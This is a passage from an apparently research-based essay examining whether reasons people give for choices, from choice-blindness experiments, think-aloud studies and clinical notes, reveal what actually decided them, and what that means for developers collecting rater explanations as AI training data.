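A week later, 41% to 47% of the altered answers that participants had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figure was 12% to 17%. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people work out what they think partly from what they believe they have said, and that arguing for a position gives them further evidence that they hold it.

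The evidence that explaining adds to the shift is weaker than the table suggests. Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned who had to explain, but participants chose whether to accept a false answer. Those who had to explain corrected about ten percentage points more of the false answers, so the ones who still accepted them may have been easier to move in the first place. Across all the false answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about three points to the shift within the session, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. However, people's initial confidence in an answer did not predict how far they moved, which is some evidence against the idea that those who accepted false answers were easier to move. People who talked for longer about an answer they had accepted did not move further either, so if explaining matters, the amount of talk is not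 the reason.

If the effect is real, it creates a problem for anyone who collects reasons from the same rater all day. Suppose she picks an answer for its length but writes that she liked its friendly tone. Writing that may lead her to favour friendly answers later. If it does, a developer who compares her comment with her later labels will find that they agree, and may conclude that she knew her criterion all along, even though writing the comment helped create it.

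This may not happen often. When the tablet had not altered an answer, participants who explained it gave much the same rating later as those who only acknowledged it. The danger is greatest when a stated reason doesn't match the original judgment, and a developer usually can't tell when that has happened. Ratings of AI answers may also change more or less easily than opinions about schools.

### Do people really fail to notice?

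All of these detection rates depend on people saying that something is wrong. A participant who notices a swap may keep quiet because she thinks she pressed the wrong key, doesn't care, or would rather not accuse the experimenter of cheating.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such covert detection in people's pupils. Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a screen, with photographs in one experiment and faces in another. In 8 of 30 trials, the computer swapped in the rejected picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, and they widened more on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap. Some participants also indicated afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly detect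 the swap but hesitate to report it.

That goes further than the pupil data allow, because a person's pupils can react to something she isn't aware of. In an online experiment by Rieznik and colleagues, people who did not ask to change an altered answer gave it an average confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for comparable unaltered answers. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this difference as unconscious detection. The pupil study is also small for the finer comparisons it needs. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed data on swaps that they reported neither at the time nor afterwards.

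Some of the Lund results are also hard to explain by reluctance to speak up. Many participants were astonished when the experimenters revealed the trick, and someone who had kept quiet out of politeness would have little reason to hold a different opinion a week later. Some of the silent participants had probably noticed and others had not. Those who had noticed were not confabulating, since they knew they were making up a reason, but their reasons would be no better as training data for a developer.

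### Guided recall

People can also remember their choices much better than the face experiment suggests. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated it in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), using the Lund group's pictures and three swaps per participant. For two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for a reason in the usual way, and participants noticed about as rarely as those in the original experiment. For the third, an interviewer first helped participants recall how they had made their choice, and they then detected 80% of these swaps.

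The interviewer took the participant back to the moment of choosing and asked what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling, rather than asking for her reasons. Whenever she began to justify herself or generalize, the interviewer steered her back to that moment. The interviewer also watched for signs that she was reliving it, such as slower speech or an unfocused gaze. Interviewers need training to use this method, and using it on thousands of preference labels would be expensive.

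Some of the improvement to 80% may not come from the interviewer's skill. During the guided interview, the picture lay face down on the table, so the participant had time to go over her memory of the original face before a different one could interfere with it. On the other trials, she looked at the swapped face as she explained herself. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by leaving the card face down for equally long while the interviewer asks an ordinary "why?".

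The other limit is that a participant may recall exactly which woman she chose and how her eye moved over the picture, and still be wrong about what attracted her. Petitmengin and colleagues measured whether people caught the swap, which does not establish what decided the choice. Still, the guided descriptions came after the choice, so they count as reasons reconstructed later, and the people who gave them caught the swap much more often. How someone asks about a choice can evidently matter a great deal, even when the timing is roughly the same.

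### Are ordinary reasons confabulated too?

In the swapped trials, people invent reasons for choices they did not make, and these reasons look just like their reasons for real choices. This raises the possibility that they invent those as well. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues write that the method itself is neutral on the question, and they treat widespread confabulation about real choices as a hypothesis for further experiments.

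The generalization would fail even if people arrived at both kinds of reason in the same way. Suppose people always explain a choice by looking at the option in front of them and naming what they like about it. This produces a false reason when the face has been swapped, but often a true one when it hasn't, because what appeals to them now probably appealed to them a few seconds ago. This would explain why people were so easily fooled in Lund yet reported fairly accurately, in Morris and colleagues' experiments, what had mattered to them in choosing a home. It would also explain why the shoppers never mentioned position, since they couldn't see it by looking at a stocking.

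It is also not certain that people are wrong about their choice. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett distinguish two interpretations of choice blindness. On one, the participant's choice is still the first face, and she is mistaken when she says she chose the second. On the other, her choice has changed without her realizing it. She now prefers the second face, and her reason may be a good explanation of that new preference.

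One way to tell a changed opinion from a mistaken report is to ask people to choose again, which is roughly what Strandberg and colleagues did. Minutes after accepting a false answer, participants put about 70% of their new ratings on the false side of the scale. In those cases their opinion does seem to have changed. In the other 30% or so, accepting the false answer looks more like a mistaken report. But participants gave the new ratings after they had acknowledged or explained the false answer, so doing that may have changed their opinion, and the change need not have come before they gave their reasons.

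The two interpretations have much the same consequence for training data. The label records the rater's first choice, but her reason explains a different one. If her preference has changed, the reason may predict her next label quite well, but it is still the wrong explanation for the label it accompanies.

Someone who gives a reason before choosing can't make this error, because she has no false outcome to explain. This supports the first premise, that later reasons misstate the deciding criterion more often, but only slightly. Raters who fill in a comment box normally see the answer they actually picked. The participants in these experiments also explained themselves only after choosing, so the results can't show whether they would have been more accurate beforehand. An experimenter could find out more by having people talk while they compare the two faces, then swapping the pictures and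 asking for reasons again. Where the second account contradicted the first, the experimenter could see how much of it came from the picture in the person's hand.

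## Thinking aloud during a decision

A rater who talks while she compares two answers may say what she is weighing before she has a choice to defend. Whether her comments help a developer depends on how much of her thinking she can put into words and whether talking changes which answer she picks. Psychologists have mostly studied thinking aloud with puzzles and arithmetic, where they can compare what someone says with the steps the task requires.

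### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report whatever they are paying attention to. Short-term memory holds this information, but only a few items at a time, so new thoughts tend to replace older ones. Some thoughts also enter long-term memory, and people can retrieve some of these later. They cannot report anything that never passed through short-term memory.

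Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head, for example, will at some point hold 315, which is 7 times 45, in memory while she works out the rest. She can say "315" as she thinks it, and can probably recall it a few seconds later. But if someone asks how she knows that 3 plus 4 is 7, she has no steps to describe, because the answer just came to her.

On this theory, reports go wrong when people have to retrieve a thought that has faded or infer a cause they never thought about. Fading is a particular problem in a long run of similar tasks, because people confuse one with another. A rater who has just judged forty pairs about dates may remember an error from three pairs ago as part of the current one. Ericsson and Simon argue that the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were inferring their reasons, since they had paid no attention to where the stockings lay. If so, the shoppers' answers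 are poor evidence about how well people report things they did pay attention to.

The form of the question also matters. An experimenter who wants to know whether someone solving a problem set herself a particular subgoal can ask whether she used that subgoal, ask whether she used any and which, or let her mention it unprompted. Ericsson and Simon consider an unprompted mention the strongest evidence, because she could say yes to a direct question without remembering anything. By the same logic, a rater's tick beside "accuracy" is weaker evidence than her muttering that the canal opened in 1869. The tick may still be right, since people choosing homes answered direct questions about their criteria quite accurately.

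### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much a person has to do before she can speak. At Level 1, she voices a thought that is already in words, like the "315" in the multiplication. At Level 2, she puts into words something she was thinking in another form. In the 8-puzzle, where players slide numbered tiles into a required arrangement, a player who sees where a tile should go has to translate that into "move 7 up". At Level 3, she has to select or produce thoughts to fit the instructions. Drivers in some experiments have to report every traffic hazard they notice, so they must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. Giving reasons also belongs at Level 3, because people often have no reason in mind until someone asks for one.

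Ericsson and Simon predicted that talking at Level 1 would change nothing, Level 2 might slow people down, and Level 3 could change how they do the task. A rater who is only thinking aloud might say, "1869, and this one has 1896, that can't be right." If her instructions ask her to explain why she prefers the first answer, she also has to decide which of the things she noticed made her prefer it. She may not have considered that before, and doing so could lead her to notice a difference she would otherwise have missed.

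The experiments they reviewed mostly fit these predictions. In one, by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence while figuring out which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who talked took around 50% longer. Gagné and Smith instead had some people state a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another. Those who gave reasons found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterward.

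Wilder and Harvey followed this up by having some players state their reasons only to themselves. These players also needed fewer moves, and did as well as the players who spoke. Having to find a reason, rather than saying it aloud, seems to have changed how people played. If raters are similar, a developer can't avoid the effect by telling them to think of a reason but write it down only after they have chosen.

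### How much talking changes the result

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies of thinking aloud. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that they found no effect on performance, on average, when people only voiced their current thoughts. Performance improved when people also had to give further information, such as an explanation of their thinking. If explaining also changes raters' choices, their explanations will not account for labels they give in silence.

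An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, complete visual patterns, add three-digit numbers in their heads and choose between gambles. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report straight after each problem. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the addition problems and raised it by 20 points on the gambles, but made no significant difference across the four tasks combined.

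Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain the result for addition, because talking interferes with keeping partial sums in mind. It does not explain the result for the gambles, whose numbers are easy to say aloud. Students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff. One pair offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, worth about $2.21 and $2.32 on average, so students had to multiply to be sure which was better. Russo and colleagues speculate that students who knew a researcher would hear their mistakes did the multiplication instead of taking a shortcut.

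Choosing between gambles is the most similar of these tasks to choosing between two answers. But in each task, only six students thought aloud and six others worked in silence, so a couple of unusually careful students could have produced much of the difference between the groups.

Larger and more recent experiments have found less effect from thinking aloud. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 99 people questions with a tempting wrong answer. One asked what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, but many people say first. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right or how often they gave the tempting answer.

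*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 640 people who thought aloud while playing the Game of 24 with 60 who played without being told to talk. Players combine four numbers to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. On the same problems, people who thought aloud succeeded 49% of the time and the others 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The think-aloud group took slightly longer, at 125 seconds compared with 118. Both groups found much the same problems hard, which is some evidence that talking did not change how people approached them.

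All of these experiments scored people against correct answers. Preference labels often have no agreed correct answer, and even when they do, people's choices can change while their score stays the same. Raters who talk and raters who don't might each prefer the accurate answer in 70% of pairs, but in different pairs. Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group whenever researchers collect think-aloud reports. A developer could give the same pairs to silent and talking raters and compare the labels pair by pair.

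### Reports during and after the same task

Russo and colleagues also compared what students said while working with what they said immediately afterward. Students who reported afterward with only their own answer in view mentioned fewer thoughts than students who had talked while working. The difference ranged from 25% on the addition task to 74% on the visual pattern task. On the addition and gamble tasks, the students who reported afterward mostly left out early steps and remembered their conclusions better.

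Other students saw the original problem again while they recalled their thoughts. They made an average of 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 from the students who had talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspect that some of the extra statements were fabricated, since anyone looking at the numbers can work out what she must have done. But the students who talked while adding may also have left steps unsaid, because talking was interfering with their sums. Neither group's statements could be checked against a perfect record of what the students had thought.

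These results support the view that later reports lose information and perhaps add information that was never there. They do not show how often a later report names the wrong deciding criterion, because the researchers counted types of statements but did not test what caused each answer. The results also suggest another drawback of showing a rater both answers again when asking for her reasons, since she can use them to construct a reason she never had.

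### Asking for reasons before a choice

Developers who ask raters for reasons before the label usually want them to say what is good or bad about each answer, not just record passing thoughts. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating them, some students did a similar task, writing down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who had written about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who had written about the jams.

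The students who analysed their reasons probably weren't trying to please a reader. In the procedure Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe, the experimenter tells students that the sheet they write on is only for organizing their thoughts, and then throws it away. A second experimenter, who doesn't know what each student wrote about, collects the ratings anonymously.

Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which they then use to choose. A student who likes a jam may find its lumps easier to describe than its flavour, and after writing "lumpy" she may rate it lower. Her reason would then name what really decided her rating, but only because she was asked for a reason. The MIT Press Reader article notes that students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, though it suggests the students may have wanted to appear consistent.

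The article also gives reasons to doubt that the experiment shows thinking is harmful in general. People without training have few words for flavours. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, people who wrote their reasons after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but only five people did this. A rater who has both answers on her screen has less to remember, and a wrong date is easier to put into words than a taste. If she is judging which answer has the warmer tone, though, her reasons may be hard to put into words, as they are with jam.

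In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Evaluating all the attributes could also make the courses seem more alike. A developer who has raters score two answers on ten criteria before choosing might therefore weaken the raters' preferences as well as change them.

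Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about reasons could lead people to a better-informed attitude, although they argue that the change in attitude can also do harm. Either way, the judgment has changed, which counts against the second premise.

The students' reasons were thrown away, whereas a rater's comments usually go to someone who can use them to judge her work. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how such accountability affects judgments and choices, including when it helps, harms or makes no difference. Timing is one of the conditions that matter. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps most when people have not yet taken a position, don't know their audience's views and respect that audience. His own experiment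 on political issues also suggested that the first two conditions matter.

A developer could create these conditions by telling raters, before they read a pair, that a respected reviewer will go through their reasons, without revealing what the reviewer prefers. That may well produce more careful labels, but it may also produce different mistakes. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people better at estimating probabilities, and other research in which it made them more easily distracted by information of little relevance. A rater who expects questions might give too much weight to the two sentences about the company that dug the canal, because they give her something to write about.

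Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish between changing what people say they think and changing how they think. If expecting a review changes only what a rater says, her stated reason may no longer match her label, but if it changes how she thinks, the label may change too.

### What reports add to a record of choices

Even an imperfect think-aloud report can contain information that choices do not. In the experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, people solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. In 47% of the failures on the division problems, the recordings contained no sign that the person had tried division. From the answers alone, one might have guessed that these people had tried to divide and made mistakes.

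Until recently, collecting such evidence from hundreds of people was impractical. Wurgaft and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically and had a language model turn each transcript into a map of the steps the person had tried. Human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to map 50 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mapped all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours, for $74. It agreed with the human coders less closely than they agreed with each other. At that price, a developer could afford large numbers of recorded thoughts, including thoughts recorded alongside actions for training agents.

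Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether what people say while deciding helps to predict their choices. Their 72 participants talked through 19 choices between risky options. For each person, a language model then wrote small programs meant to reproduce how that person chose. In one condition the model was given only some of the person's choices, and in the other it was also given what the person had said. Xie and colleagues scored the programs on ten choices the model had not been given.

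Adding the reports improved predictions for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Adding the reports also changed which type of program was best for 69.4% of participants. Some programs calculated an overall value for each option before comparing them, some were based on the difference between the options, and some followed if-then rules. Among participants whose choices alone had suggested a program based on differences, the best program for 57% became one that valued each option separately.

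This second result is hard to interpret because a language model can write different programs from the same information. Xie and colleagues repeated each search ten times, but they do not report how often the best program would change type if they reran the whole procedure with the same information. Some of the 69.4% may come from this variation rather than from what people said.

A different type of program also need not predict different choices. Suppose one program gives the options values U(A) and U(B), and converts them into a probability of choosing A with the formula on the left. Another takes the difference between the values and applies the logistic function σ, as on the right:

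e^(βU(A)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B))) = σ(β[U(A) − U(B)])

The two sides are always equal, so no number of choices could show which calculation a person made. What she said might lead the language model to write one program rather than the other, but her choices could not confirm that the program was right.

A better fit also doesn't prove that people reported the real process. Suppose the Suez rater says, while comparing the first few pairs, that she is looking for the accurate answer. A program based on her words would predict every remaining label in the batch even if she was choosing entirely by length, because accuracy and length are confounded in that batch. Another limitation is that everyone in the experiment by Xie and colleagues talked while choosing. Russo and colleagues found that talking can change how people choose between gambles, so the programs may describe choices people would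 not have made in silence.

### What goes unsaid

A person thinking aloud will not report an influence she never attends to, however honest she is. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses, acknowledges that they could put into words only what they were focusing on, so their reports might leave out anything that affected them automatically. Similarly, a rater swayed by an answer's length may truthfully say "this one seems better" without thinking about length.

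Asking her directly whether length mattered would not solve this, because she would have to infer the answer, as the shoppers did, and the question might make her pay attention to length in later pairs. A developer who only asks raters to voice their thoughts will probably disturb their judgments less, but will miss criteria the raters never think about. Asking for an explanation produces some answer about those criteria, accurate or not, but is more likely to change the choice.

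Fast judgments leave little to report even when they are correct. People can recognize something familiar within about a tenth of a second, and Ericsson and Simon argue that people have no access to the steps in between. In Byrd and colleagues' in-person experiment, about 20% of correct answers came without any spoken reason or sign of reconsideration. Some people just said "2nd". The recording cannot show whether they reflected silently, saw the answer at once or already knew the question.

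Practice has a similar effect. As people repeat a task, they attend to fewer of its steps, so they have less to say. Ericsson and Simon describe a study of mental multiplication in which two of the faster participants, after practising, voiced only the original problem and the intermediate results. A rater who has compared thousands of answers may choose within seconds and have little to say about her choice, although her judgment may be among the most valuable for training.

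Some people also say nothing useful for more ordinary reasons. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the problem, even though a program reminded people to speak when they went quiet. One remedy is to prompt people at fixed points. In *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening*, researchers placed 66 small red dots in a leaflet and asked readers to comment at each one. A developer could put similar markers in the answers that raters compare. Raters would say more, but the markers might prompt some thoughts they would not otherwise have had.

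## What clinical records show about reasons written at the time and afterwards

Doctors write down what they find and decide as part of their job, and record-keeping rules require them to do it promptly. Researchers who compared recordings of some consultations and ward rounds with the notes found that the notes often leave out what people said and sometimes describe examinations that no observer saw. Most of these comparisons test whether the notes record facts and times accurately. Only a few studies test whether the reasons doctors give are the ones that determined their judgments.

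### What counts as a contemporaneous record

Regulators of clinical trials expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. *Good documentation practice in clinical research* (Bargaje, 2011) says staff should document information "in the correct time frame along with the flow of events". If they cannot enter an observation when they make it, they should record the order of events, and define and justify how much delay is acceptable.

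A record can count as written at the time and still be a reconstruction. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, studied clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians could finish a note during the visit or up to 24 hours later. Suppose a doctor there prescribes an antibiotic for a cough at ten in the morning and explains the prescription in a note at six in the evening. She has met the deadline, but she is reconstructing her reason eight hours later, after a day of seeing other patients.

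Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*. The doctors said they often finished their ward-round notes hours after the round.

Software designed for live recording does not solve the problem either. *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of "Real-Time" Electronic Health Record Documentation* (Morris, Couperus and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of more than 400 nurses about a "real-time" program for recording cardiac arrests. Most admitted filling it in afterwards. Nearly 43% believed this made the record more accurate, and they mentioned being able to check details with colleagues as one advantage. They may be right about details such as when the patient received a drug, but colleagues can't tell a doctor why she ordered it unless she said so at the time.

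### Notes compared with recordings

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits. The observers recorded audio and ticked off each examination they saw. The doctors thought they were in a time-and-motion study.

An emergency note usually lists the groups of symptoms the doctor asked about, such as breathing or digestion, and the parts of the body she examined. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the symptom groups in the notes. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations that they could check.

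Much of the gap in symptoms comes from one stock phrase. In over half of the notes, the doctor wrote that all other symptoms were negative, and Berdahl and colleagues counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 groups. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2%.

The unconfirmed examinations were also mostly of body parts largely unrelated to the patient's complaint. When patients came in with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 examinations of those areas, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors probably based their decisions on examinations they had done, but a model trained on such a note cannot distinguish those findings from the rest.

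On surgical wards, most errors were omissions. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 ward-round encounters at two Australian hospitals and compared what the team said with what an intern wrote in the notes. Clinicians graded each point by how much harm omitting it could do. Of the 1,230 points graded as major, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly, left out 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. In one case, a clinician wanted to remove a urinary drain because every line carries a risk of infection, but the intern wrote that the catheter and drain should stay in.

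Notes may be more likely to omit reasons than decisions. Treloar and colleagues' example of a minor point is someone explaining how they reached a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. The notes left out 40.6% of minor points, but these included other kinds of remark, so the figure does not measure how many reasons were omitted. Interns also varied widely in how much they recorded, with individual accuracy on major points ranging from 35.5% to 88.9%.

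Weiner and colleagues found both kinds of error in the notes from 49 video-recorded primary care visits. Reviewers judged that only 31% of the notes fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised. Nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. The doctors' notes omitted 455 findings and contained 181 false ones.

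A model trained on clinical notes may miss the criterion that decided a case if the note omits it, or learn a wrong one if the note contains a false entry. A developer can sometimes catch a false entry by checking it against the rest of the patient's record. A missing reason is harder to notice because a note can look complete without it.

These studies offer little evidence on whether notes written sooner are more accurate. Weiner and colleagues compared the quality of 11 clinicians' notes with how often each clinician had met the 24-hour deadline over six months, and saw no clear pattern. Eleven people are too few to rule one out, and the deadline does not separate notes written during the visit from notes written that evening. In the emergency departments, scribes, who can write while the doctor works, helped with about half of the notes. Observers confirmed nearly the same share of examinations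 in notes with a scribe (53.6%) as in notes without one (52.8%).

The cardiac arrest study is harder to interpret because neither of its records is a reliable standard. For 52 arrests in a heart unit, Morris, Couperus and colleagues compared the electronic record with a report by another nurse who was present. The nurse reported that 47 patients had received epinephrine within five minutes, but the electronic record supported this for only 42. Agreement on epinephrine timing was weak, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the patient's initial heart rhythm was 0.82. The nurse could see and correct the electronic record, so a disagreement doesn't show which account was wrong.

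### Studies that test doctors' reasons

A video recording can show a doctor examining a patient's chest, but not what made her prescribe a drug. To find that out, researchers need to vary the facts of a case or ask doctors to think aloud. They have used both methods to study how general practitioners decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked doctors in and around Plymouth, England, to rate how likely they were to prescribe for each of 130 imaginary patients, who varied on 13 factors. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how much weight each doctor gave each factor. Straight after the last case, the doctors said how much each factor had influenced them. The table shows how many doctors said that a factor made them more likely to prescribe, and how many gave ratings that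 showed a statistically significant effect in that direction.

| | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed this effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said a factor had not influenced them, but not reliably right when they said one had. Every factor in the table is a legitimate medical reason to prescribe, so the errors fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices by citing plausible causes. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once.

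The table probably overstates the doctors' errors somewhat. With 130 cases, the analysis could miss a small effect, so some doctors who cited family history may have given it a little weight. Even so, training a model on their explanations would teach it to consider many more factors than most of the doctors noticeably used.

Backlund (2003), in *General practitioners' decision-making on drug treatment of hypercholesterolaemia*, collected reasons while Swedish doctors were deciding whether to prescribe a drug for high cholesterol. The doctors thought aloud as a computer showed them each case one screen at a time. Half of them also rated at every screen how inclined they were to prescribe. Their remarks for and against the drug shifted in much the same way as their ratings.

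This is some evidence that what doctors say while deciding reflects how their decision is developing. It is weaker evidence that the facts they mention persuaded them, since a doctor leaning towards the drug for another reason might also start to mention points in its favour.

After the doctors had thought aloud through six cases, Backlund asked them to describe in general how they thought about treating high cholesterol. In several of the cases they had departed from the guidelines, even when they could state the relevant guidance, often citing the patient's way of life. A model trained on the general accounts might therefore learn the guidelines but miss the exceptions, which appear in the think-aloud reports. The general accounts were not necessarily wrong, because the doctors were answering a broader question.

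Both studies also show that naming a factor may not reveal how it affected the decision. Some doctors favoured the drug for smokers because they thought smoking added to the patient's risk. Others thought a smoker should quit first, or that the drug would be wasted on someone who smoked. In Plymouth, 11 doctors said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe and 19 said it made them less likely. If "smoker" is written beside a prescription, a reader can't tell whether the doctor prescribed because of the smoking or despite it.

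The most direct test would compare what the same doctor said about the same patient during and after the decision. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023) collected nearly the right data for this in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*. Seven junior doctors in a Danish emergency department said what they were thinking while they dealt with real patients. An average of 16 days later, they recalled the case, read a transcript of what they had said, and explained why they had thought and acted as they did. The researchers merged the two reports to get the fullest possible account of each case, so they did not compare them. A comparison would have to use what the doctors recalled before they read the transcript.

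Researchers more often interview doctors only afterwards. In chart-stimulated recall, an interviewer uses a patient's record to help the doctor remember the case and then asks about her reasoning (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017, *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*). *What differentiates primary care physicians who predominantly prescribe diuretics*, which used the method with 29 doctors, argues that it helps because doctors often misjudge their own habits and records leave things out. But the record may shape what the doctor remembers. If her note mentions only the patient's blood pressure, she may explain her choice of drug by blood pressure alone and forget that the patient had asked for a cheaper one.

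It is unclear how much delay matters in such interviews. *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation* reviewed studies that showed participants a video of the consultation instead of the record. Only 18 papers gave the delay before the interview, and in 16 of them it was two weeks or less. The reviewers could not tell whether longer delays led to poorer recall. In *Assessment of Clinician Decision-making on Cancer Screening Cessation in Older Adults*, some of the decisions were months or years old. The interviews also suggested that doctors had not always made these decisions consciously, in which case asking sooner might not have helped.

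### Knowing how the case turned out

By the time a doctor explains a decision, she may know what happened to the patient. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. It often comes with outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested for outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners. Everyone read the same four descriptions of patients and their care, but the ending varied at random. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who did not learn the outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 88% of those who read that the patient had done well and 44% of those who read that the patient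 had done badly. Doctors in the last group also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who did not learn the outcome.

Two other cases produced similar biases. The outcome made no difference in the fourth, a headache case that the researchers had chosen as an example of excellent care. Knowing the outcome may matter less when there is little to criticize in the care.

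Outcomes can also affect a judgment without appearing in the reasons for it. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors to grade junior doctors' decisions in six written cases and to give feedback. In one case, a junior doctor treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The decision was the same in both versions of the case, but the patient recovered in one and deteriorated because of an undiagnosed clot in the other.

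Across the six cases, supervisors gave an average grade of 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad, on a scale where 6 is a pass. Only the outcome differed, so it must have caused the difference in grades. But 97% of the points in their feedback were about how the junior doctor had reached the diagnosis. Someone who read only the feedback would conclude that the supervisors had ignored the outcome.

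The supervisors may not have been confabulating. The junior doctor really had failed to consider another diagnosis, and the bad outcome may have led supervisors to notice this or take it more seriously. If so, a supervisor who criticized the mistake would be giving a real reason for the low grade, but leaving out that she would have been more lenient if the patient had recovered. A model trained on her feedback would learn a sensible criterion, but not why she failed one junior doctor and passed another who had made the same decision.

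These doctors were judging other people's decisions. Someone explaining her own decision may remember what she knew at the time, but she also has more reason to defend herself. It is safest to collect her reasons before the test results arrive. Similarly, a developer who asks raters to explain old labels could avoid telling them which answers turned out to be correct.

### Payment, templates and AI drafts

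Doctors also write notes for readers who have little interest in how the doctor reached a decision. In the United States, what a doctor can bill for depends on what she documents, and lawyers may later use her notes in court. Bargaje quotes a maxim from research training, "What is not documented is not done!", which gives people a reason to write down anything they might need to prove. Billing rules and legal risk may help explain why the emergency doctors listed so many symptoms they had not asked about.

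In the clinics that Weiner and colleagues studied, a template could fill a note with generic findings from a physical examination, which the clinician was supposed to correct. If she forgot, the note described an examination she had not done. But templates can also help by reminding clinicians to record things they would otherwise forget.

People asked for a reason on the spot often give a useless one or none. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides of computer drug warnings by staff at two Saudi hospitals. Staff could choose a reason from a menu, but in 37.7% of cases they chose none, and the most common choice, "physician approved override", did not explain the decision. They typed their own reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Raters who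 must fill in a comment box hundreds of times a day may also give meaningless reasons.

The reason written in a ward-round note may not come from any one person. *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* describes how a junior doctor records the understanding the team has reached, sometimes with the reasons for it. An intern told the researchers that whoever was writing decided whether to include the consultant's impressions. Another said that the written version becomes "our sort of gospel", so the note can influence what the team later believes it decided.

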